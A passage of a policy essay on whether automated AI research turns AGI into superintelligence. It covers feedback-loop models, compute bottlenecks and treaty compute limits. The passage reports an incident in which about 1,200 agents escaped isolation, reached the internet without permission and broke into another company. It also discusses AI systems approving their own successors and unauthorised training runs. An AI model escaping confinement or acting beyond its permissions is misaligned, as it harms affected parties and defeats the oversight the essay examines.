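The coding company Cursor has dealt with the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the company tested groups of agents by asking them to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. Its old system got stuck on conflicting edits. In the new one, planners divided up the goal and workers wrote the code. Two planners sometimes unknowingly built the same thing in different ways, so Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicting edits. The new system could make 1,000 changes a second, and every version of it passed the whole test suite. SQLite's code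 is public, so the models may have seen it in training, and few other kinds of work come with millions of test questions. Even so, Cursor removed much of the difficulty of coordinating agents by reorganising the group, without waiting for better models.

### Whether such a group would meet the strict definition

DeepMind's definition of ASI requires at least 100,000 person-years of expert work within about a year. The AGI's training cluster could plausibly supply that much by itself, though estimates range from about a tenth of it to thirty times as much. A copy can work 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 690,000 copies working at human speed would do about 3 million person-years of work annually. If they used as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did, they would do between 110,000 and 1.1 million person-years. Inefficient use of the chips might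 reduce any of these figures by up to 90%.

But the definition requires hours of expert work, and an AGI is only as capable as a typical person at most tasks. A hundred thousand typical people could not replace a physics department by voting on the answers, but they could study. An AI workforce has a large advantage here, because once one copy learns a subject, all the others can have the same knowledge. Dwarkesh's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgment and unwritten knowledge. Human firms can't do this, since they have to find, train and keep each expert separately. But Dwarkesh's AGIs can do almost anything that any human can, which is a much higher bar than matching a typical person.

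It is less clear that a system of median ability could become an expert. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers could make a copy a specialist by giving it many lifetimes of simulated experience. They also observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, as when the same general model is given different instructions, and that most of the gains come from working in parallel. Human organisations benefit from real differences between their members, and whether nearly identical copies can achieve anything similar is an open research question.

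*Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. By that standard, a million AGIs that never read one another's work are no more intelligent than one. A group could meet this standard and still be far below DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence.

DeepMind's time limit is also difficult to meet just by running more copies. Suppose half of the experts' ten years goes on steps that have to happen in order. A group of any size would still need five years of ordinary working time for those steps, or about 14 months if it worked day and night. To meet the limit, the copies would also have to think faster than people. They could, but a cluster that runs each copy ten times as fast can run at most about a tenth as many. Faster thinking would hardly help if the slow steps were medical trials or chemical reactions.

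A large, fast group of ordinary AGIs would therefore probably meet the strict standard in software and parts of mathematics, where work splits easily and computers can check it. The group probably would not meet that standard across virtually all tasks unless its members first became experts. Weaker definitions of superintelligence are much easier to satisfy.

A market of AGIs fits some definitions of superintelligence particularly badly. Under MIRI's treaty definition, an ASI has to be able to plan humanity's destruction. A firm within a market might make plans, but the market itself doesn't. The world economy already combines billions of human minds and does many things that no team of ten thousand experts could do, yet nobody can give it a problem and expect an answer within a year.

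## Whether automated AI research leads from AGI to superintelligence

A company with a large AI workforce could assign it to AI research. Any improvements the AIs found would make that workforce larger or more capable. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and economists have since modeled it mathematically. In their models, the loop can speed up without limit or slow down.

### How the loop works

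Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a version of the loop that needs no new chips:

1. A company assigns AI systems to every part of its research, from choosing questions to writing code and running experiments.
2. The systems find better software, which here includes training methods, data and the programs around a model as well as the model's design.
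3. The better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or train more capable ones.
4. The new workforce looks for the next improvement, and the cycle starts again.

Better chips could create a similar feedback loop, but they take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

An AGI at the level of a typical person could not do AI research, because most people cannot. But AI systems may learn to do AI research before they can do most other jobs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because the work happens on computers and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. The loop might therefore start with systems that are expert at AI research but still below the human median at something else. In that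 case, a company's first AGI could already be more capable than the definition of AGI requires.

Full automation would probably bring a sudden jump in the pace of AI research, whatever happened afterwards. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of at least two million, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

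### When the loop speeds up

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because researchers duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others. β (beta) measures how much harder research becomes as the software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate a fixed team can achieve by 29%.

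Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1, slows down if r is less than 1, and stays at the same rate if r is 1.

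Suppose λ is 0.6 and r is 1.2, so β is 0.5. Each doubling of software quality then takes 93% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first. If r is 0.7 instead, β is about 0.86, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 25 times as long as the first.

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, enough to close a thousandfold gap in resources between AGI and ASI. Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months. If the first doubling took that long, ten would take a little under three years with r at 1.2 and about nine and a half years with r at 0.7.

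However, these times leave out the initial jump in research speed. If the new workforce made research ten times as fast from its first day, the ten doublings would take between three and four months with r at 1.2 and about 11 months with r at 0.7. So even if each doubling took longer than the last, as it does when r is below 1, a company could still cross a thousandfold gap within a year. With λ at 0.6, a tenfold speed-up requires about 46 times as much research labour, far less than the increase from thousands of researchers to millions. r therefore matters less than the debate about it suggests, at least if the gap is no more than a thousandfold and only labour is scarce.

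When r is above 1, the model also predicts infinite progress in finite time. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first. This cannot happen, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. They add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the rates at issue here.

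### What researchers have estimated

If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. For example, if research effort had to triple every year for software efficiency to triple every year, r would be 1. Eth and Davidson compared the two rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers to represent effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

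Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values at which the feedback loop would slow down. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, progress would become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, even without an initial jump in speed.

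A λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in one another's way. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years and requires the software to improve about a millionfold instead of a few hundredfold. People who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether the world would have time to react.

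The published estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that their analysis and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and co-authors published in 2024. Eth and Davidson also co-authored Chan's paper.

A more serious problem is that r depends on how fast software efficiency has been improving, which researchers know only roughly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes r 1. The paper also cites estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold or tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.8 for the lower estimate and about 2.1 for the higher.

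Chan and colleagues point out several other possible errors in the estimates. Companies made their past software gains while rapidly adding chips, and some of those gains work only on large training runs, so r would probably be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first phase of training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting paper authors, which could bias the result in either direction. The estimates also track the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each researcher.

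Finally, the model treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of ordinary ones could, the model underestimates the value of capability gains. Together, the estimates make it somewhat more likely than not that r is above 1 at the start, but the evidence is too weak to base policy on.

### Thorstad's objections

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could continue long enough to lead to superintelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a complex process eventually holds back the rest, and that computing has physical limits. He also argues that large improvements in hardware have produced only modest improvements in what computers can do.

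Nobody in this debate denies that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues accept that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has needed more and more researchers. But the model already includes this effect as β, so Thorstad has to make the stronger claim that research gets harder faster than an AI workforce can grow. Human history is a poor guide to whether this is true, because the supply of human researchers grows slowly. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold, and Chan and colleagues think a fully automated workforce might grow that much in months or years.

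Modest improvements in AI can still lead to accelerating progress. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whatever the starting level. This is the pattern Thorstad describes, in which exponential growth in resources brings only steady gains. But if each extra point makes AI research a fixed percentage more productive, the productivity gains compound, and progress can speed up.

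Thorstad's doubt about how long the growth could last is harder to answer. Genewein and colleagues agree that such growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, and say that nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. This matters more the further superintelligence is from AGI. The jump from AGI to DeepMind's strict version of ASI might take ten million times as much effective compute, or about 23 doublings instead of ten. With λ at 0.6, 23 doublings take about 12 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.2, and about 300 times as long if r is 0.7. In the second case, they would take more than eleven years even if research were ten times as fast from the start. Thorstad's argument therefore does little to rule out a thousandfold improvement in software, but it is a good reason to doubt that the loop would quickly produce a system that could replace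 a whole research field.

The loop might also improve some abilities much more than others. Looking for better algorithms mostly requires skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers near-term acceleration more likely in these narrow skills than in broad ones. This could produce an AI that is extraordinarily good at improving AI but much worse at running a hospital. It would not meet a definition of superintelligence that covers virtually every task, but it might meet MIRI's, which concerns the power to destroy humanity.

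Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the spurt would end.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

Automated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million of them shared the computing power that a thousand people once used for experiments, most would spend their time waiting to run theirs.

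Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in the model by making effective research effort, F, depend on research compute, K, as well as on labour, L:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is greater than 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute for experiments. If σ is less than 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort.

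With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. If K stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches 0 and F approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour would therefore only double research effort, and research would go at most twice as fast. Ten times as much labour would provide most of that gain.

The table shows how many times research effort increases for other values of σ, with equal weights and no additional compute.

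| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate of σ was 2.58. If that is right, a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

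But the researchers also tried a version of the model in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result changed because models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. The same budgets can therefore mean either that companies replaced people with cheap computing or that they paid more and more for experiments they couldn't do without.

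Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, which is too few to show which version is right. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for that year, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute. Using the wrong fraction throughout would not change the estimates of σ, but if the true fraction rose or fell over the decade, that could distort both estimates.

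One of their checks, which priced compute differently, lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. In their model, any value below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. But with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let research effort grow about 300-fold before it reached a ceiling. A ceiling that high would prevent infinite growth but do little to prevent superintelligence.

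Researchers could also learn more from the chips they have. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-sized experiment would use, and automated researchers might be better than people at finding such shortcuts. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms improve the largest training runs by the same proportion, so a company that always wants to test at the frontier can run no more tests than before.

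Some algorithms are also useful only on large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements help only until they reach a level set by the company's training compute. Past that level, further improvements add nothing until the company gets more chips.

Time could be another constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, and a million researchers can't finish it sooner just by thinking harder. They could use more efficient training methods or keep improving an existing model. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, so the second approach can produce large gains quickly, though nobody knows how many times a company could repeat it.

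The loop would also slow down if people still had to do some of the research. Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold back the rest. By Amdahl's formula, research could never go more than ten times as fast if people still did a tenth of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two kinds of software progress. More efficient software runs more copies of the same system, which would still leave people with that tenth. A more capable system might take over some of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model both software and hardware and find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Nobody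 has good data on which tasks will remain.

A real company could also buy more chips. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, better AI increases economic output, which pays for more research. Fully automating software research, along with 5% of the research in other sectors, produced infinite growth within six years. The infinite result again shows that the model no longer describes the world at that point, but the extra money does weaken the objection that chips would run short. Trammell and Korinek review models of the whole economy and conclude, more cautiously, that automating research would speed up a transformation of economic growth but might not cause one by itself.

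Even in the pessimistic case, superintelligence would follow AGI before very long. If research only doubled in speed and stayed at that pace, a thousandfold gap would close in about two years instead of almost four. A shortage of chips is a strong argument against an intelligence explosion within weeks, but a much weaker one against reaching superintelligence within a few years.

### What the companies measured in 2026

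AI systems already do a large share of the work at some AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. This automation index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

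Anthropic chose these measures, reported the results itself, and acknowledges using its own models to rate the work for the index. The figures may be accurate, but no outsider has checked them. They also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI takes over a quarter of the work but people already had enough time for that quarter, research may hardly speed up. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

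OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This system is some way from the fully automated workforce in the models, which chooses its own questions.

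AI systems are getting better at making decisions about AI research, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at this 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it probably finds them useful. But Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

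*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is the most direct attempt to test whether the loop already sustains itself. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. By its estimates, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each such doubling also doubles research effort, so each ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

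The actual figure was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

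The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 15% threshold holds if software efficiency triples every year. If it grows sixfold a year instead, r rises to about 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the figure from Anthropic's survey. The productivity gain from each ECI point has also probably been increasing, so the average gain since early 2025 understates the current gain.

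Progress on the ECI, which does not depend on what companies say about their own productivity, has not yet accelerated. The best score has risen at about the same rate since September 2024, although companies were adding staff, chips and AI assistance throughout. If AI had already made research several times as fast overall, the best score would probably have started rising faster. But research may also have become harder at about the same rate as AI became more helpful. In that case, the feedback loop is already running but has so far only kept progress steady.

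### Whether this would be an accident

To automate AI research, a company has to give AI systems access to its code and chips and let them train their successors. It can choose not to, even if it is able to. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as a very rapid series of decisions to train and use more capable systems.

But a company might automate its research for other reasons, such as making a coding assistant cheaper or keeping up with a rival. It would then be speeding up its research without having decided how far the research should go. Cost would do little to limit the research, because the improvement would come from better software on chips the company already owned.

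The pace would also make each later decision less meaningful. If research went ten times as fast, the 43 or so upgrades that might separate AGI from DeepMind's version of ASI would come every six days instead of every two months, and would take about eight and a half months in total. People could not test each model thoroughly in six days. They would have to slow down, approve models they did not understand, or let AI systems do the approving. If AI systems did the approving, the final step to superintelligence might be taken without any person having considered it.

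AI systems might also go beyond what they were asked to do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They were not doing AI research, and nothing suggests that they were trying to build a successor. But AI agents that did research and behaved this way could start a training run that their company had not authorised, and that run might produce a superintelligence that the company never intended to build.

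In the more ordinary case, where a company automates its research and ends up with superintelligence it did not want, "accident" is too generous a word, because the company would have chosen a process that many researchers had warned could produce it. The easiest time to set a limit would have been before the company handed over the research, while people still understood the systems and had time to test them. A government that wanted AGI without superintelligence would therefore have to watch that handover as well as chip purchases.

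## Where an international limit could be drawn

A treaty could ban building superintelligence. That would stop developers who knew they were building it, but anyone who built it by accident would not find out that they had broken the law until the superintelligence existed.

In their commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say they think a treaty on superintelligence has to keep anyone from building it by accident, so theirs also limits activities that come well before superintelligence. Most arms-control treaties don't need to prevent accidents, because nobody makes a nuclear warhead by mistake. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people but, as they note, does not try to stop anyone from making one by accident.

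Governments also need limits they can measure. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That number left them less to argue about than a ban on bombs that were "too destructive" would have.

### How much room for error

Suppose governments somehow knew that a model became dangerous if its developer had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. They could not set the limit just below that. Additions after training, such as tools and practice in reasoning, are often worth a fivefold increase in training compute and sometimes a twentyfold one. Training methods might also improve two- to sixfold before governments next reviewed the limit, if they did so once a year. Together, these gains could make a model as capable as one trained with 10 to 120 times the compute. The limit would therefore have to be somewhere between 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.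 (The two kinds of gain overlap a little, so the true range may be somewhat higher.)

No one knows where the danger starts, so a cautious limit has to be lower than it would be if governments knew. It will therefore prohibit many models that would have been harmless.

### What each kind of limit would catch

Governments could limit the computing power used to train or run models, the abilities of finished models, or research into better methods. Each limit would block some routes to an accidental superintelligence and leave others open.

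| Limit on | What inspectors would measure | What it would block | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to create a model | A leap from one very large training run | Better methods, additions after training, large numbers of copies |
| Inference compute | Operations per second while a system runs | Very large or very fast groups of copies | A more capable model that needs little computing, separately owned agents that work together |
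| Capabilities | Results on tests | A gradual crossing, if the tests are good enough | Abilities that nobody tests, abilities that appear only in large groups |
| Research | What researchers and their AI systems work on | Cheaper methods, new methods, automated AI research | Secret work, gains from methods that people already know |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits compute and uses capability tests as a supplement. They would prefer to limit capabilities, which are what make a system dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If a model fails a test after training, the dangerous model already exists and somebody could steal it. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of a model saved partway through training, and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

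Limits on research are the only ones in the table that would slow the fall in the resources needed to build superintelligence. They are also the hardest to define, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train its customer-service model may also have found a cheaper way to train a superintelligence.

### Two drafts with a low limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The draft treaty also banned human-level AI and superintelligence by name until an international agency had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. The compute ban covered possession and use as well as development, so taken literally, it would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4, which was trained with about 20 times the permitted compute.

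MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, uses the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP but is much more detailed. Its limits on training are as follows:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP in a single run to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list.
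- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission.

The draft sets a separate limit for existing models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had published the finished models, which people could keep using regardless of any treaty. The draft allows this but tries to prevent them from making the models much more capable.

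It also requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in declared facilities. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore train a small model quickly but would take years to train a prohibited one.

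These limits are strict enough to prevent companies from training many models like those they already sell, as well as more powerful ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because they expected methods to improve before any treaty came into force. They call their numbers guesses that need further study. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

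The draft allows exceptions under which activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with supervision. Many specialised systems wouldn't need an exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took. Training fifty such programs would take about 10²² FLOP, the most that a single run may use without permission.

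Finally, the draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. A technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to permit under supervision.

### A higher limit, with penalties for dangerous combinations

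In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a system. Companies would have to report models that exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ per second. The training limit covers all the computing behind a model's output, so a developer could not get around it by improving one model in many separate runs.

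When he proposed it, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. A one-gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s running at half speed would now perform that many operations in about 33 days. The limit would still rule out the simplest kind of overshoot, in which a company trains a model with a thousand times more compute than any before it.

At its proposed level of 10²⁰ operations per second, the limit on running speed does little to prevent a collective superintelligence. An AGI with 10¹² parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the limit would allow 5 million copies running at 10 tokens a second each. To hold a connected group to a thousand copies, governments would have to set the limit at about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is 20 H100s at full speed.

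Aguirre accepts that limits on computing are blunt and would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI unless they were quite low. He therefore adds rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Regulators would also license systems in tiers and require safety guarantees before anyone developed the most capable ones.

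Liability gives companies a strong reason to be careful about ordinary accidents. It would do much less to prevent superintelligence, because a company that expected either enormous profits or the end of civilisation would have little to fear from a lawsuit. Aguirre himself does not think liability is the right long-term protection against large-scale risks.

The three properties are also hard to keep apart. As he acknowledges, a developer who greatly improves one tends to improve the others, and somebody may easily turn a very capable, general but passive system into an autonomous one. A customer could do it by connecting the system to software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

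Of the three proposals, Aguirre's comes closest to allowing AGI while preventing superintelligence. He wants to "close the Gates" to both, but by AGI he means an autonomous system that matches or exceeds the best humans, while DeepMind's definition requires only the level of a typical person. The closing chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, "The choice before us", proposes holding AI's general capability at approximately human level. Some systems that DeepMind would call AGI could therefore be legal under this limit.

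### How quickly the limits would have to fall

A fixed limit on compute becomes less strict as methods improve. Miotti and MIRI chose the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years apart. If methods improved threefold a year in between, MIRI's limit would permit models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when Miotti chose it. 10²⁷ FLOP is 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but after three and a half years of progress at that rate, it would achieve what would have taken more than 2,000 times GPT-4's compute at the start.

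To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved. The table shows what three of the limits would have to be after five years.

| Limit at the start | After 5 years of threefold annual progress | After 5 years of sixfold annual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's training limit: 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MIRI's training ban: 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
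| MIRI's threshold for approval: 10²² FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

MIRI's limits would soon become impossible to enforce. A single H100 running efficiently could reach 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in about seven weeks and 1.3 × 10²⁰ in a day and a half. Governments would have to track individual chips and, before long, ordinary gaming computers. Aguirre's training limit starts high enough to remain practical for longer, but it permits far more capable models in the meantime.

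His limit on running speed would also have to fall, because the computing needed for a fixed workload has been falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the limit after five years would have to be about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s.

Miotti foresaw the problem and proposed a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds. MIRI's draft is quicker because the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that, so either could block a permanent reduction, perhaps because its companies had already invested in models of the permitted size.

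Scher and colleagues propose restricting research so that compute limits would not have to fall so quickly. They are also concerned about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and an annual review might come too late for a discovery like that. A method unlike today's neural networks might even need too little compute for any limit to catch, which Byrnes considers likely. Aguirre proposes no comparable restriction on research in his essay, and he concedes that better methods could eventually make compute limits largely irrelevant. He sees the limits mainly as a way to gain time.

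If a research ban worked perfectly, the compute limits could stay where they were. If it only halved annual progress on a logarithmic scale, progress would slow from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year, and the limits would last twice as long.

### Whether to stop before AGI or pause there

MIRI's draft agreement aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so it would not give the world AGI without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that stopping later would be much harder. Before such an AGI exists, inspectors mainly have to make sure that nobody is training a better model. Once it exists, they also have to control how people use it, because it could find more efficient methods that undermine the limits on computing.

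Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, mainly because safety researchers would learn faster once they had the real system to study. They could test it in confined conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its help. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months and fast for about another year, then to slow once the easiest problems are solved. A month's pause just after AGI would therefore reduce the risk more than a month's pause before it.

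If that is right, stopping early wastes time studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. In many of the scenarios Bostrom models, the best pause lasts months or a few years. However, his models assume the burst of safety progress, and nobody has data on it. He also declines to define precisely where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. That is reasonable in a paper about timing, but a treaty that allowed AGI and prohibited superintelligence would have to define the boundary.

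Bostrom intends his pause to end with superintelligence, not to keep the world at AGI. He worries that it could become permanent, or that governments could keep extending it because each new deadline also felt too soon. MIRI's researchers also expect the restrictions to end someday, but they are prepared to wait for decades. One possible condition for ending them is that researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

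Some AI developers also want AGI first because it could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team as groups that have worked towards this. They consider it a gamble because an early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to use. The plan also requires that the AGI either wants to help or does useful work under guard despite not wanting to.

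The second option has looked harder since OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation in July 2026. The agents weren't AGIs, and OpenAI has presumably learned from the incident, but a safety team studying an AGI would depend on the same kind of confinement.

Bostrom's pause also requires someone to hold back a finished and valuable system. Aguirre warns that once a company has spent heavily on building a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others may try to steal it. A company with a long lead could resist for a while, but Bostrom writes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which is too short for even the first year of the safety research he hopes for. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. His plan may therefore need an international agreement too, and unless governments had prepared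 it in advance, they would have to negotiate it when the system was already finished and the pressure to use it was high.

MIRI's plan has a different timing problem. Its draft treats the use of existing models as low-risk because, as of August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. AI now does much more AI research, at least by Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures, so a treaty that froze training today would leave in use models that are much more useful for research than its drafters assumed. By their own reasoning, the treaty would now need stronger controls on inference.

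### What a halt would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt and nearly 1.9 billion during a thirty-year one. Avoiding a halt would not prevent all of these deaths, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to people.

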